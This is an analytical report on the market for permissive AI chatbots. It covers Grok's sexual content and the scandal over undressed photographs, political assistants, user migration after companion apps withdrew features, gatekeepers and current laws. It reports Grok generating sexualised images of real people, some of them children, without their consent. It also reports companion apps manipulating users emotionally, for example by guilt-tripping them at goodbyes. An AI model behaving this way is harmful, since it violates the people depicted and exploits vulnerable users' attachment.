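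This is weak evidence for any particular number, because the estimate came from two unnamed people and nobody has published the logs behind it. "Traffic" could mean requests, data or computing time, and all three give great weight to people who generate images in bulk. SpaceX reported in its filing that users made 10 billion images and 2 billion videos a month in early 2026, but not how many were sexual. That is about 85 images a month for each of the 117 million users, so a minority of very active users probably made most of them. Sexual material could therefore be most of the traffic even if most users never asked for any.

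There is better evidence that xAI pursued this demand deliberately. The Washington Post's *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users* draws on internal documents and accounts from more than half a dozen former employees. It describes Musk promoting a measure called "user active seconds" while the company released sexualised companions and relaxed its limits on sexual material, a policy that ended in an international scandal over images of real people. According to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns and frustration*, one former employee told The Verge that Musk regarded safety measures as censorship, which is a different motive, though both accounts may be true.

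If the estimate of well over half is roughly right, Grok's size is mainly evidence of demand for sexual content. The political brand may have attracted attention and given xAI a principled reason for having fewer limits, but people who came for pornography would probably have used a politically neutral service with the same rules. Grok's 117 million users would therefore be a badly misleading measure of the market for an "anti-woke" assistant.

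The risk section of SpaceX's IPO filing names Grok's permissive "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes as threats to the company's reputation, according to *SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing*. That warning is likely to matter more to a bank choosing software for its staff than to a teenager choosing an app, and businesses are the customers Grok Bot most needs.

### Gab's and Truth Social's assistants

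The smaller sellers avoid xAI's costs by using other companies' technology. Gab, a social network popular with the far right, opened an AI service in January 2024 with dozens of characters, including Adolf Hitler. Its default assistant is Arya, whose leaked instructions were to question the Holocaust and the safety of vaccines. Gab is far too small to have trained a leading model, so it presumably adapted one that another company had released. Arya was still running in June 2026, when The Washington Post tested it.

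Truth Social, the network owned by Trump's media company, added a search assistant called Truth Search AI in August 2025. The AI search company Perplexity supplies the technology, and Truth Social chooses which websites it can use. Journalists found that the assistant relied heavily on conservative outlets such as Fox News and that it contradicted Trump, for example by answering that the 2020 election was not stolen.

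Neither company publishes audited user numbers for its assistant, so the size of this market is unknown. Trump Media reported total revenue of only $3.6 million in 2024, the last full year before its assistant existed.

A seller can enter this market for almost nothing and still find it difficult to deliver the character it advertises. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, which reports political quizzes given to five mainstream chatbots and two overtly political ones, describes the performance of the newer conservative products as uneven. Arya tends to give left-leaning arguments more often than right-leaning ones, which suggests that instructions only partly override what a model learned in training. RightWingGPT shows that cheap retraining can produce a consistent slant on quiz questions, but an assistant has to answer many other kinds of question, and each correction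 risks side effects like those xAI discovered in July 2025.

### Social networks with looser rules

Gab, founded in 2016, Parler, founded in 2018, and Truth Social, which opened in 2022, had fewer rules than Twitter but attracted few users. The Pew Research Center reported in 2022 that 6 per cent of American adults regularly got news from at least one of seven alternative sites, including these three. In its 2025 survey, 3 per cent of adults used Truth Social and 21 per cent used X, even though the US president posted on Truth Social almost every day.

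The poor growth of Gab and Parler is only weak evidence that a permissive assistant would stay small. A social network is only useful if other people are on it, so someone who dislikes Twitter's rules but wants to reach journalists, customers or opponents has to stay where those people are. A new network attracts mostly people who care more about the rules than the audience, and their presence puts off everyone else. An assistant does not have this problem, because it gives the same answers however many people use it.

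Assistants also lose customers more easily than social networks do. People stay on a network because their friends and followers are there, while a user can switch to a better assistant without persuading anyone else to move. Saved conversations and habit keep some users from leaving, but a small seller has had little time to build up either.

Twitter shows how an established firm can fill a niche. Musk bought it in 2022, relaxed its rules and restored many banned accounts. People who wanted fewer restrictions could now have them without giving up Twitter's large audience, so the smaller networks lost much of their purpose. OpenAI or Google could do the same to sellers of political assistants by letting users choose a blunter or more conservative manner.

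### The federal order against "woke AI"

The American government has tried to create demand for neutral models by refusing to buy others. On 23 July 2025 Trump signed an order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that requires language models bought by agencies to follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means that a model should put accuracy first and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means that developers should not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless a user asks for them or can readily see them. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of the ideology it opposes. It does not restrict what companies sell to other customers.

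An openly conservative assistant gains little from these rules, because a deliberate political slant in either direction breaks the neutrality principle. The government's budget office issued guidance in December 2025 and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures. Agencies must obtain documents describing a model and its acceptable uses, and must have a way for staff to report biased output. The guidance doesn't require a model to reach a particular score on a political test, so a developer can largely comply by supplying documents.

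In August and September 2025, after the order, the government's purchasing agency announced deals for ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, each at a dollar or less per agency. The order therefore did not immediately direct purchases to Grok, and prices that low give almost no indication of what an agency would pay for neutrality.

The order's effect on the models is also uncertain. Stray and colleagues write that companies responded by tuning their models against tests of neutrality. Anthropic told Claude in its system prompt to avoid volunteering political opinions and to be able to state opposing views convincingly, Fortune reported in November 2025. xAI has instructed Grok to take a "truth-seeking, non-partisan viewpoint" when a user tries to force a partisan answer. Yet in the Washington Post's test almost a year after the order, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 per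 cent of its answers, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93 per cent. Both companies sell to the same government under the same rules, so the difference between their models probably comes from the companies' own choices.

Refusals fell at about this time. Dai and colleagues found that GPT-5, which OpenAI released two weeks after the order, refused less than GPT-4.1 on almost every social issue they tracked. But OpenAI had already promised "intellectual freedom" in February, five months before Trump signed the order.

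## Where users of sexual and companion chatbots go when a provider withdraws

Grok's traffic suggests that sexual content attracts more use than political character does, and several providers have taken sexual content away from people who already had it. Users' tastes don't change overnight, so a sudden change in their behavior after a withdrawal is probably a response to it. But no published study seems to have followed the same chatbot users through a withdrawal to count how many moved to another service, stayed or stopped altogether. The evidence consists of traffic estimates, app ratings, Reddit posts and interviews with people who run rival services. It establishes that rivals appeared, but not how much use they took over.

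### Tumblr's ban on adult content

The clearest fall in traffic was at Tumblr, a blogging site rather than a chatbot provider, which had a large audience for erotic art and pornography. Tumblr banned sexually explicit material from 17 December 2018, a month after Apple removed its app from the company's store because of child sexual abuse material. Tumblr enforced the ban with software that sometimes mistook pictures of dogs and superheroes for pornography, according to Innovation Village.

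Tumblr's traffic fell from 521 million page views in December to 370 million in February, or 29 per cent, according to PinkNews' *Tumblr suffers 150 million drop in traffic after porn ban* (2019), which used estimates by the analytics firm Similarweb. Because February is three days shorter than December, the daily average fell by only about 21 per cent. But the porn ban had already applied for half of December, so Tumblr's normal traffic may have been higher than the December figure.

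IFLScience cites an earlier study in which up to 22 per cent of Tumblr's users looked at adult content. It doesn't follow that those users left and everyone else stayed, because the study counted people while Similarweb counted page views, and some bloggers left because the software had wrongly flagged their work.

Some users tried smaller networks such as Mastodon and Pillowfort, but nobody measured how many. The share of adult use that moved could be much larger or smaller than the fall in Tumblr's traffic. People who left may have found erotic blogs elsewhere or stopped looking at them, and some who stayed for the fan art may have looked for pornography on another site.

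In 2018, people who only wanted explicit pictures could easily find them elsewhere, but those who had built a community around them lost more. The film-maker Courtney Trouble told PinkNews that the ban would deprive queer and trans users of "a vital social component".

*Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (2020) comes closer to measuring how much activity moves. It examined two Reddit communities, r/The_Donald (a forum for Trump supporters) and r/Incels, after they moved to their own websites. It found that both became less active and attracted fewer newcomers. The average member posted more, but mainly because the most active people were the most likely to move. Users who could be matched across Reddit and the new sites posted less. The Trump forum also became more hostile towards its opponents. Chatbot use may well move more completely than forum posts do, because users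 can leave one by one.

### AI Dungeon's filter and NovelAI

AI Dungeon is a text game in which players type what their character does and a language model continues the story. The startup Latitude launched it in late 2019, and it had more than a million players within six weeks. By 2021 it depended on OpenAI's GPT-3. Many players used it for erotica, and Vice quoted a researcher who estimated that almost half of them had taken part in sexual stories.

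In April 2021 Latitude added a filter to AI Dungeon to block stories that sexualised children. OpenAI had changed its policy to forbid such stories, and Latitude agreed with the change. But according to AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters*, Latitude had very little time to either build its own filter or adopt OpenAI's, which also blocked ordinary sex and fantasy violence. The filter it rushed out blocked many harmless stories, and its moderators could read what was flagged. Players objected to the mistakes and the loss of privacy, so those who left did not necessarily want the forbidden material. The game's Google Play rating, once as high as 4.8, fell to 2.6, according to Utah Business.

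NovelAI, a subscription service for writing stories with AI, opened to the public in June 2021, about seven weeks after the filter appeared. It encrypted users' stories and did not filter them. HoloAI offered a similar service, and people could run the free program KoboldAI on their own computers. These projects could start quickly because EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, released GPT-Neo in March and GPT-J in June. GPT-J had 6 billion parameters, compared with 175 billion for the largest version of GPT-3, so players who moved gained freedom and privacy but got a much weaker model.

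Neither company has published figures showing how many players moved. The app rating reflects the views of people angry enough to leave a rating, and some of them may have kept playing. Latitude also restored part of what its players had lost. Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* (2021) reports that in August 2021 Latitude and OpenAI agreed to send requests caught by OpenAI's filter to Latitude's own models instead of blocking them. Latitude's own rules still applied, but for a love scene between adults, OpenAI's restriction now mostly determined which model wrote it.

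### Replika's removal of erotic role-play

Replika gives each user a single companion to talk to over months or years. Subscribers, who paid $19.99 a month or $69.96 a year, could also use it for erotic role-play. On 3 February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. Replika strengthened its age checks and removed erotic role-play worldwide. Companions that used to flirt now replied "let's change the subject". On 24 March the company let users return to the earlier version, but only if they had joined before 1 February.

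*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) examines 12,793 posts from Replika communities on Reddit in January and February 2023. The number of posts rose from 93 a day before the app update to 374 a day after it, and the number that software classed as negative rose from about 23 a day to 141. Posts that mentioned refunds increased from 3 to 321 in total, and posts that mentioned mental health problems from 4 to 63. The researchers also read 100 of the posts that the software had classed as sad. In 60 of them, users linked their sadness to changes in their Replika, and in 40 they described having lost it completely.

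The posts are good evidence that users were distressed but poor evidence that they left. The 3,784 people who wrote them were about 0.15 per cent of the 2.5 million active users that the researchers attribute to Replika, and someone who posted about a refund may not have cancelled their subscription. Some users stayed and looked for ways around the filter.

Users who threaten to leave a service often stay. In 2023 Reddit forced the closure of several popular apps for reading the site. Waltenberger, Voggenreiter and colleagues found in *Reddit Rehab* (2025) that 22 per cent of those apps' users left Reddit permanently, as did 45 per cent of those who had openly threatened to. Reddit's users could still reach the same forums through the official app, so they had less reason to leave than Replika's subscribers, who had lost a feature altogether.

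Users who wanted another companion could switch to existing apps. De Freitas and his co-authors list Chai, with 4 million active users, and Character.AI, with 28 million, although Character.AI filtered sexual content. For people who had joined Replika before February, the most convenient replacement was the old version, which Replika restored after seven weeks.

Other customers had wanted less sexual content. *AI-induced sexual harassment* (2025) describes users who came to Replika for emotional support and were upset when it sent them sexual messages or images. Some accused the company of using sex to sell subscriptions. The February update may have improved the app for these users, so any single setting for everyone would have disappointed one group or the other.

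### Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors

Character.AI users write characters for other people to talk to. The company had always filtered sexual content, which left room for more permissive rivals such as Chub and JanitorAI. After families sued, one of them over the suicide of a 14-year-old boy, the company added tools for parents, limits on romantic dialogue with minors, and reminders of time spent. Dataconomy (2025) reports that the number of Character.AI users under 18 then fell noticeably.

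In October 2025 the company announced that minors would lose open-ended chat by 25 November. In the meantime it limited them to two hours a day and introduced age checks. Some of the heaviest young users kept an hour a day for a few weeks longer. Minors could still make videos and interactive stories.

Web traffic does not show a large loss of audience after the ban. The site had about 184 million visits a month before it, according to Jones in *Teens are upset that they can't speak to Character.AI chatbots anymore*. Similarweb estimated 191.3 million for December, the first full month after the ban. These figures exclude the mobile app, and Similarweb does not report visitors under 18 separately. Minors may have been too few to affect the total, or adults may have replaced them. Some minors may also have given a false age or come back for the stories.

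The large rivals' figures are mixed. PolyBuzz, the site that Similarweb considered most like Character.AI, rose from 1,111th to 870th in its global website ranking between November and December, a considerable gain for one month, though the cause is unknown. JanitorAI's visits rose from 130.2 million in November to 138.2 million in December, according to the tool directory entry *JanitorAI*. Because December is a day longer, average daily visits rose by only about 3 per cent, which is within the normal variation for the year.

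Small sellers openly recruited the banned users. Many teenagers asked for alternatives on Reddit, and developers replied with links to their own sites, according to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (2026). Dennis Colley launched HereHaven in January 2026 and said its core users were roughly 16 to 25. "You'd be stupid not to, right?" he said of trying to profit from the departures. Noé Campo built Seewa AI alone in three weeks and launched it in March. Minh Luong, who ran OpenCharacter by himself, found his first 10,000 users by commenting on Reddit and paying a few TikTok influencers. By the time he spoke to the Bureau, the platform had about 100,000 users and he had sold it.

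New providers entered the market very quickly, but not all of them earned much. Seewa had nearly 400 users and about $100 a month in revenue. Its cheaper subscription costs $12.49 a month, so at most eight users, or 2 per cent, were paying.

The replacements also had weaker safeguards. Many of the sites that the Bureau reviewed checked users' ages only with a tick box, and it found characters built around incest and self-harm, including one looking for a "perfect suicide partner". Campo and Luong could both read users' private conversations, although Seewa advertised that it encrypted them. Luong let people connect models without safeguards and found some of the resulting chats "quite disturbing". The Bureau's journalists were looking for problems, but *Mapping the Parasocial AI Market* (Qian, Izumikawa and colleagues, 2025), a broader review of the policies of popular companion sites in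 Britain, also judged age verification weak at 15 of the 16 sites that had any.

Rudolf Fancsiki, who runs a role-play app in Romania with his wife, told the Bureau that stricter age checks would drive users away. This gives a small seller a reason to keep its checks weak, especially if many of its users have just lost access elsewhere because of their age. Minors who switch services after a ban may therefore end up on a more dangerous one. The evidence does not show how many of Character.AI's young users did so.

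### The size and shape of the market

A few large sites get most of the visits to specialised companion services, and their users stay much longer than ChatGPT's. The visit counts below are estimates and exclude mobile apps. The figures for JanitorAI come from a different source, so small differences between it and its rivals mean little.

| Service | Monthly web visits | Average visit |
|---|---|---|
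| Character.AI, December 2025 | 191.3 million | 18 minutes |
| JanitorAI, December 2025 | 138.2 million | 19 minutes |
| PolyBuzz, November 2025 | 33.6 million | 16 minutes |
| ChatGPT, December 2025 | 5.5 billion | 7 minutes |

The number of users depends on what counts as a companion. Autonomy's *Me, myself and AI* (2025) estimates that English-language companion apps have 68 million monthly users and 16 million daily users. In *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026), 20 per cent of respondents had tried a companion, but nearly a third of those had used one only once or twice. About 9 per cent of all respondents used one at least weekly.

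Qian and colleagues examined 110 platforms, using traffic from early 2025, and estimated 1.1 to 2.2 billion visits a month worldwide. The range is wide because they included companionship on general assistants such as ChatGPT, which they estimated at 3.4 to 39.8 per cent of those assistants' use. Romantic and sexual sites had about 29 million visitors a month, more than twice as many as sites that combined several kinds of companionship. But their visitors came back three times a month on average, compared with 16 times for the combined sites.

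The researchers suggest that people return so rarely because the sexual services are not good enough, in which case better models would increase use. People may also want pornography less often than conversation. A new seller could grow by improving its product under the first explanation, but would have to keep finding new customers under the second.

Qian and colleagues could find revenue figures for only 4 per cent of the romantic and sexual companies, about two of the 49. Companion apps took in $82 million through app stores in the first half of 2025, according to Gadget Review's *AI Companion Apps Hit $120M as Digital Relationships Go Mainstream* (2025), which used figures from the research firm Appfigures. The top tenth of the 337 apps with any revenue took 89 per cent of it. If that split applied to the half-year, the leading 34 apps averaged about $2.1 million each and the other 303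 about $30,000. These figures leave out payments on websites, where many explicit services charge.

Turnover is high, since 128 of the 337 apps had launched in 2025. BusinessGhana notes that Appfigures did not count apps that had already failed and disappeared from the stores, so the true rate is higher. New sellers keep arriving, but a typical one earns too little to employ anyone.

Subscriptions usually cost $10 to $25 a month. Seewa allows ten free messages a day, while HereHaven offers unlimited free messages but charges for longer replies and additional personas. Qian and colleagues found that some services charge specifically to unlock explicit content, which is more direct evidence of willingness to pay for permissiveness than most research on refusals provides.

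A chatbot company can have a large audience and still lose money. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 with about 12 million monthly users, at least 2 million of them children, according to KQED's *Your Chatbot Just Went Bankrupt. What Happens Now to Your User Data?* (2026). Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales*, reports that computing made up 45 per cent of its costs. Each month, the company earned about 21 cents per user from advertising and lost about 67 cents per user. Its chief executive also blamed legal costs and investors' fear of lawsuits, so the bankruptcy cannot show whether stricter limits drove away too many customers. It does suggest that the users rivals compete for are expensive to serve and bring in little money.

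No survey shows which models the whole market uses, and many services do not disclose theirs. Explicit services have good reason to use open-weight models, because no outside lab can withdraw them. Chub used Llama 2, and Muah.AI used uncensored derivatives of such models. Kajiwoto lets users choose among underlying models, often from different companies, according to *Privacy in Human-AI Romantic Relationships* (2026). Character.AI offers only a choice of modes.

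Many people use closed general assistants for companionship. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), a study of a Reddit community for people with AI partners, found that 36.7 per cent used ChatGPT, 2.6 per cent Character.AI and 1.3 per cent local or open-weight models. OpenAI later dropped its plan to allow erotica, so it competes for lonely people without offering everything some of them want. The study covers only one community, and people who mainly want explicit role-play probably gather elsewhere.

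### Attachment to one character

Users can get an erotic story from any competent model, but a rival can't supply the particular companion someone misses. Attachment is therefore a switching cost, something a customer loses by changing supplier even if the new product is just as good.

Suppose a companion app removes a feature worth E dollars a month to a user. Let A be the value of the user's relationship with that companion, and D the value of the original service's lead in quality over a rival. At equal prices, the user leaves only if E is greater than A + D. With invented values of $10 for E, $15 for A and $2 for D, the user stays.

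A new restriction can also damage the companion itself. If the update destroys 60 per cent of the relationship's value, only $6 of A is left. Staying now preserves $8 of value, less than the $10 feature that the rival offers, so the user moves entirely to the rival. The rival can restore the feature but not the relationship, so the user is still $17 a month worse off than before the update.

The research on Replika suggests that updates damage relationships in this way. In an experiment, De Freitas and his co-authors asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update. On a scale from 0 to 100, expected mourning averaged 8 when the companion stayed the same and 51 when it became cold and rejected them. The second figure fell to 39 when users had the option to restore the original. The researchers found that people mourned because they felt the companion was no longer the same one. That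 helps explain why Replika brought back the old version instead of only offering refunds.

Even an improvement to a companion can upset its users. In another experiment, users imagined that their companion had become more capable and could now love more than 600 other people at once. Expected mourning averaged 40, compared with 14 when they imagined no change. Attached users may therefore not see a rival's better model as an upgrade.

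It is uncertain how strongly users in general are attached to their companions. In a survey of 101 Replika users, people felt closer to their companion than to a close friend, but less close than to a close family member. However, the researchers recruited them from Replika's fan communities, where casual users are rare. Their experiments also measured what people expected to feel, not whether they would cancel a subscription. In the community studied in *My Boyfriend is AI*, only 2.9 per cent of cases involved switching platforms. This is consistent with strong attachment, but users may also have stayed because they were satisfied with ChatGPT.

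Attachment probably matters less on sites with many characters. Qian and colleagues found that half of Character.AI's ten most popular characters came from existing games and anime. A rival can easily offer its own versions of these characters, but it can't as easily reproduce months of shared conversation. A 13-year-old quoted in WDEF's *Character.AI Bans Users Under 18, Sparking Teen Grief Over Lost AI Relationships* said, "I'm losing the memories I had with these bots."

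Sellers deliberately strengthen these ties. Campo's software emails users who have been away for several days with a message based on their last conversation, such as "I miss you, is your boss still annoying you?" De Freitas also studied 1,200 goodbyes on six popular companion apps and found that 37.4 per cent of the apps' replies used emotional manipulation, such as making the user feel guilty about leaving. A small seller that takes a customer from another seller can therefore make that customer loyal within weeks.

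Character.AI's users may soon have to move. The company will close the platform if it cannot sell it by 17 December, according to *An Update on Character.ai* (2026). Brinsa writes in *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* that one bidder has offered $10 million for a package that includes the app and users' chat histories, provided the histories can be transferred without asking users again. Those records would let the buyer continue users' relationships with their chatbots, which no other rival could do.

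## How payment companies, app stores and laws can close a market

Small companion services were recruiting Character.AI's young users within weeks of its ban, but each still needed a payment processor, a company to rent it computers, and a legal right to operate. A service can lose any of these even when customers are still willing to pay.

In *Repugnance as a Constraint on Markets*, the economist Alvin Roth (2007) calls a trade repugnant when some people want to make it and others want to prevent them. He argues that this dislike can limit a market as firmly as technology does. Californians, for example, voted in 1998 to ban the sale of horse meat for human consumption, although it is an ordinary food in parts of Europe. What people find repugnant changes over time. Many societies once banned lending at interest and allowed slavery. People may also object to an exchange only because money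 is involved. Almost every country forbids selling a kidney, though people admire someone who gives one to a stranger.

Erotica about invented adults fits Roth's description well. A card company that refuses to handle it may only be protecting its reputation among people who would never buy it. A nude image of a real woman made without her consent is different, because it harms her whether or not onlookers disapprove. Gatekeepers often put both in one category of "adult content", so a seller of erotica can be penalized for the risks of selling nonconsensual images.

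### Card networks

Visa and Mastercard rarely deal with sellers directly. They set rules for the banks that accept card payments for sellers, and can fine a bank if one of its customers breaks them. The bank, or a processor working with it, may therefore drop a seller that seems risky before the card network has examined it. Mastercard forbids transactions that are illegal or that it judges could damage its reputation. In July 2025 the computer game shop Steam removed some sexual games after its processors cited that rule, though Mastercard said it had not evaluated any game.

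Some processors specialise in sellers that others avoid, but they often take more than 10 per cent of each payment, compared with about 3 per cent for an ordinary online shop. Suppose the permissive seller in the worked example charges $20 a month and keeps $5 of it. If its processing fee rises from 3 to 12 per cent, it keeps $3.20 and needs about 26,000 customers instead of 16,700 to recover $1 million in a year. The seller can avoid the card networks by accepting cryptocurrency, but many customers won't go to the trouble of buying it.

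The best-known case of payment companies withdrawing service involved Pornhub, which in 2020 let anyone upload videos. On 4 December, the New York Times columnist Nicholas Kristof described recordings of child rape on the site. Six days later, Visa and Mastercard stopped processing payments there, and Mastercard said its own investigation had found unlawful material. By 14 December, Pornhub had removed every video from unverified uploaders, cutting its catalogue from more than 13 million videos to about 3 million.

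Pornhub survived the loss of card payments because most visitors paid nothing and advertisers supplied much of its income. It kept selling subscriptions through cryptocurrency and bank transfers. In August 2022, after a judge allowed a lawsuit against Visa to proceed, the card networks also suspended payments to its owner's advertising business. Performers who sold their own videos lost card payments too, although they had done nothing wrong. The networks had far more effect on what Pornhub carried than on whether it stayed open.

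Mastercard then tightened its rules for all adult sites. Since October 2021 they have had to verify the age and identity of everyone who uploads or appears in their material, review that material before publication and resolve complaints within seven working days. OnlyFans, where performers sell subscriptions to their fans, already checked its performers' identities, but on 19 August 2021 it announced that it would ban sexually explicit material from October. Its founder, Tim Stokely, told the Financial Times that banks were the reason and named three that had rejected its transfers or closed accounts. OnlyFans suspended the plan on 25 August, saying it had the assurances it needed.

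OnlyFans could negotiate because it was already a very large customer. Its users spent about $7.2 billion in the year to November 2024. Seewa, the companion service with revenue of about $100 a month, would have no such leverage over a bank.

Civitai's case is closest to the market for permissive models. People use the site to share image models, including add-on files for particular styles or faces, and can pay to generate images on Civitai's computers. In April 2025 Civitai banned several kinds of content, including incest, to satisfy its payment processor. The processor still left in May because, according to Civitai, it did not want to support explicit AI images. Civitai then banned models and images of real people, and told users that the specialist payment companies it was talking to required this.

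Civitai kept its explicit material about invented people and sold Buzz for cryptocurrency. By late 2025 it also accepted cards again, for a separate balance that users could spend only on non-sexual images. The card companies had made legal explicit material harder to buy and removed another, far more harmful product from the site.

Some of the models Civitai removed soon reappeared elsewhere. Researchers at Oxford had counted nearly 35,000 downloadable models for making images of particular people, most of them on Civitai and 96 per cent of them depicting women. In July 2025, 404 Media reported that users had copied more than 5,000 such models from Civitai to Hugging Face. If the two counts are comparable, about one in seven had been copied within two months. The files worked as well as before, but users who had run them on Civitai's computers had to find other computers to run them on.

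### App stores, hosts and cloud providers

Apple bars overtly sexual apps from its store, and Google bars apps that claim to undress people. A seller can avoid both rules by running a website instead. JanitorAI does this and gets well over 100 million visits a month. A seller without an app loses the customers who look for software only in an app store, but it avoids the store's commission of 15 to 30 per cent.

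The app stores enforce their rules unevenly. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, found dozens of undressing apps in both Apple's and Google's stores. That month three American senators asked the two companies to remove X and Grok over sexualised images, but both apps stayed. Removing X would have angered millions of customers and a very powerful owner, a risk the stores hardly face when they remove a little-known app.

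Model hosts such as Hugging Face can delete a model's file and close its maker's account, which makes the model harder to find. But volunteers have usually already copied popular models, so the maker can send users to a copy. The maker can also share the file directly between computers. Either option costs very little.

A cloud provider has more power over a seller that runs a large model, because the seller constantly needs the provider's chips. Amazon stopped hosting the social network Parler in January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol, and Parler was offline for about a month before it returned with another host. A gap that long could put a company that charges monthly subscriptions out of business. But a provider doesn't normally read what its customers' models write, so it acts only after someone complains.

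*The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that sites that undress people in photographs still rely on Google and on Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites. At least two sent users' photographs to a model they labelled as Alibaba's open-weight Qwen. These sites have therefore found the cheap model that the argument predicts, but they still depend on companies that could refuse to serve them.

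### Investors

Investors matter most before a seller has customers, when it still has to pay its fixed cost. *The Price of Sin* (Hong and Kacperczyk, 2009) found that pension funds, universities and other institutions under public scrutiny held fewer shares in American tobacco, alcohol and gambling companies than in similar companies in other industries. Fewer analysts followed these companies, and their shares returned about a quarter of a percentage point more a month, or roughly 3 percentage points a year.

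If some investors refuse to buy a company's shares, the price falls until the remaining investors find it attractive, so the company has to sell a larger stake to raise the same money. If shareholders require an extra 3 per cent return, raising $10 million costs the company an extra $300,000 a year. The size of this penalty is disputed. Blitz and Fabozzi (2017), in *Sin Stocks Revisited*, attributed the higher returns on sin stocks to characteristics such as profitability, which also raise returns in other industries.

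Both studies cover listed companies, which have thousands of possible shareholders. A startup may approach only 20 funds, and some funds have promised their own backers not to invest in pornography. OnlyFans reportedly struggled to find investors in 2021 despite large profits. But Andreessen Horowitz invested in Civitai, and Venice raised $65 million while advertising uncensored AI. Investors seem to object much less when a business also offers privacy, image tools or access to many models.

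### Grok and the undressed photographs

Elon Musk's xAI, since renamed SpaceX Super Intelligence, had its own social network and plenty of money, so it depended less on gatekeepers than a startup would. In December 2025 it gave all Grok users tools for generating and editing images, according to a lawsuit described in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026). Someone on X could reply to a woman's photograph with a short request, and Grok would publish an altered version. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* reports that Grok usually refused to produce nudity but would put the person in revealing clothes.

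Three estimates describe the scale:

- Bloomberg reported an analysis that found up to 6,700 sexualised images an hour during one day in late December, or about 160,000 a day if the peak rate had lasted.
- The New York Times (2026) estimated that at least 1.8 million of the 4.4 million images Grok posted in nine days were sexualised images of women, which is about 200,000 a day.
- The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, estimated 3 million sexualised images of men, women and children in 11 days, or about 270,000 a day.

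Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that the third estimate came from a random sample of 20,000 images out of 4.6 million. An AI-assisted analysis classed 12,995 of them as sexualised. The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days* reports that the definition covered underwear and swimwear as well as sexual positions, so the total would include pictures like the one Musk reposted of himself in a bikini. Nobody knows how many of the people in the sexualised images had consented.

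The centre also estimated that 23,000 of the images showed children. That estimate rests on only about 100 images in the sample, so the true number could be anywhere between roughly 19,000 and 28,000 from sampling error alone. The lower figure would still be about 1,700 images a day. Some of these images may not meet the legal definition of child sexual abuse material, because the centre used the same broad definition here.

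On 8 January X limited the image tools to paying subscribers. The undressing decreased but did not stop, according to The Verge Today's *In nine days, Grok shared 1.8 million sexualized images of women* (2026). A paywall discourages casual users and gives the company a payment record for the rest, but it also lets the company earn money from the abuse. Virginia's attorney general later wrote that the change "simply made that generation profitable". Charging money made the practice more offensive to its critics, as with the kidney sales Roth discusses.

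Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. On 14 January X stopped all users from editing photographs to show real people in revealing clothing, and it blocked them from generating such images where they are illegal. Grok's separate app could reportedly still undress people in photographs. Governments lifted some bans after the company added safeguards, according to the OECD's *Grok AI Generates Millions of Harmful Deepfake Images* (2026).

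The safeguards did not end the problem. Reuters found that Grok still produced sexualised images of people even when the user said those people had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described explicit images still on the platform.

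Regulators have taken much longer to reach decisions than X took to change the product. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened an investigation on 12 January and in October began deciding whether X had broken the law. The European Commission opened its own on 26 January and had not reached a decision by early December. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, notes that X had published three annual reports on the risks of its service without assessing Grok in any of them.

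In the United States, California began investigating xAI in January. Three teenagers in Tennessee have sued, and one of them alleges that abusers made sexual images from her school photographs (Harrison Dupré, *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*, 2026). On 23 November, Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies for misleading consumers about Grok's safeguards. Virginia alleges that Musk and his colleagues chose weak safeguards to set Grok apart from its rivals and win market share, which would be a case of horizontal differentiation (The Record, *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images*, 2026).

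No court has ruled on these allegations. The company calls such images abhorrent and says it acted promptly when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool. Virginia is seeking $2,500 for each wilful violation. At that rate, 146,000 violations would cost as much as Grok and X subscriptions earned in 2025, although nobody yet knows how a court would count violations.

### The laws now in force

Lawmakers have concentrated on images of real people and on children. The table gives the position in early December 2026.

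| Law | Status | What it does | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Take It Down Act | Criminal ban since May 2025, removal duty since May 2026 | Bans publishing intimate images without consent, including AI images, and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them after a valid request | Making an image of an adult without publishing it |
| California's companion chatbot law, SB 243 | In force since January 2026 | Requires a plan for suicidal users and, for known minors, reminders to take breaks and measures against sexual images | Erotic chat between adults and chatbots |
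| EU ban on undressing tools | Applies since 2 December 2026 | Bans AI systems that make intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material | Sites outside the EU that ignore it |
| UK intimate image offences | Creation offence since February 2026 | Ban making or requesting such images as well as sharing them | Private use that police can't see |
| UK Online Safety Act | Age checks since July 2025 | Requires age checks for pornography and action against illegal material that users share | Some chatbots that only talk to one user |
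| US state age-verification laws | In about half the states, and the Supreme Court upheld Texas's in June 2025 | Require age checks on sites with a large share of sexual material | Sites that do not comply, and users who disguise their location |

None of these laws prevents a company from selling adults an assistant that writes erotica or political satire, but they raise the cost of serving a mixed audience. California's law lets an injured user claim at least $1,000 for each violation, about ten months of Seewa's revenue.

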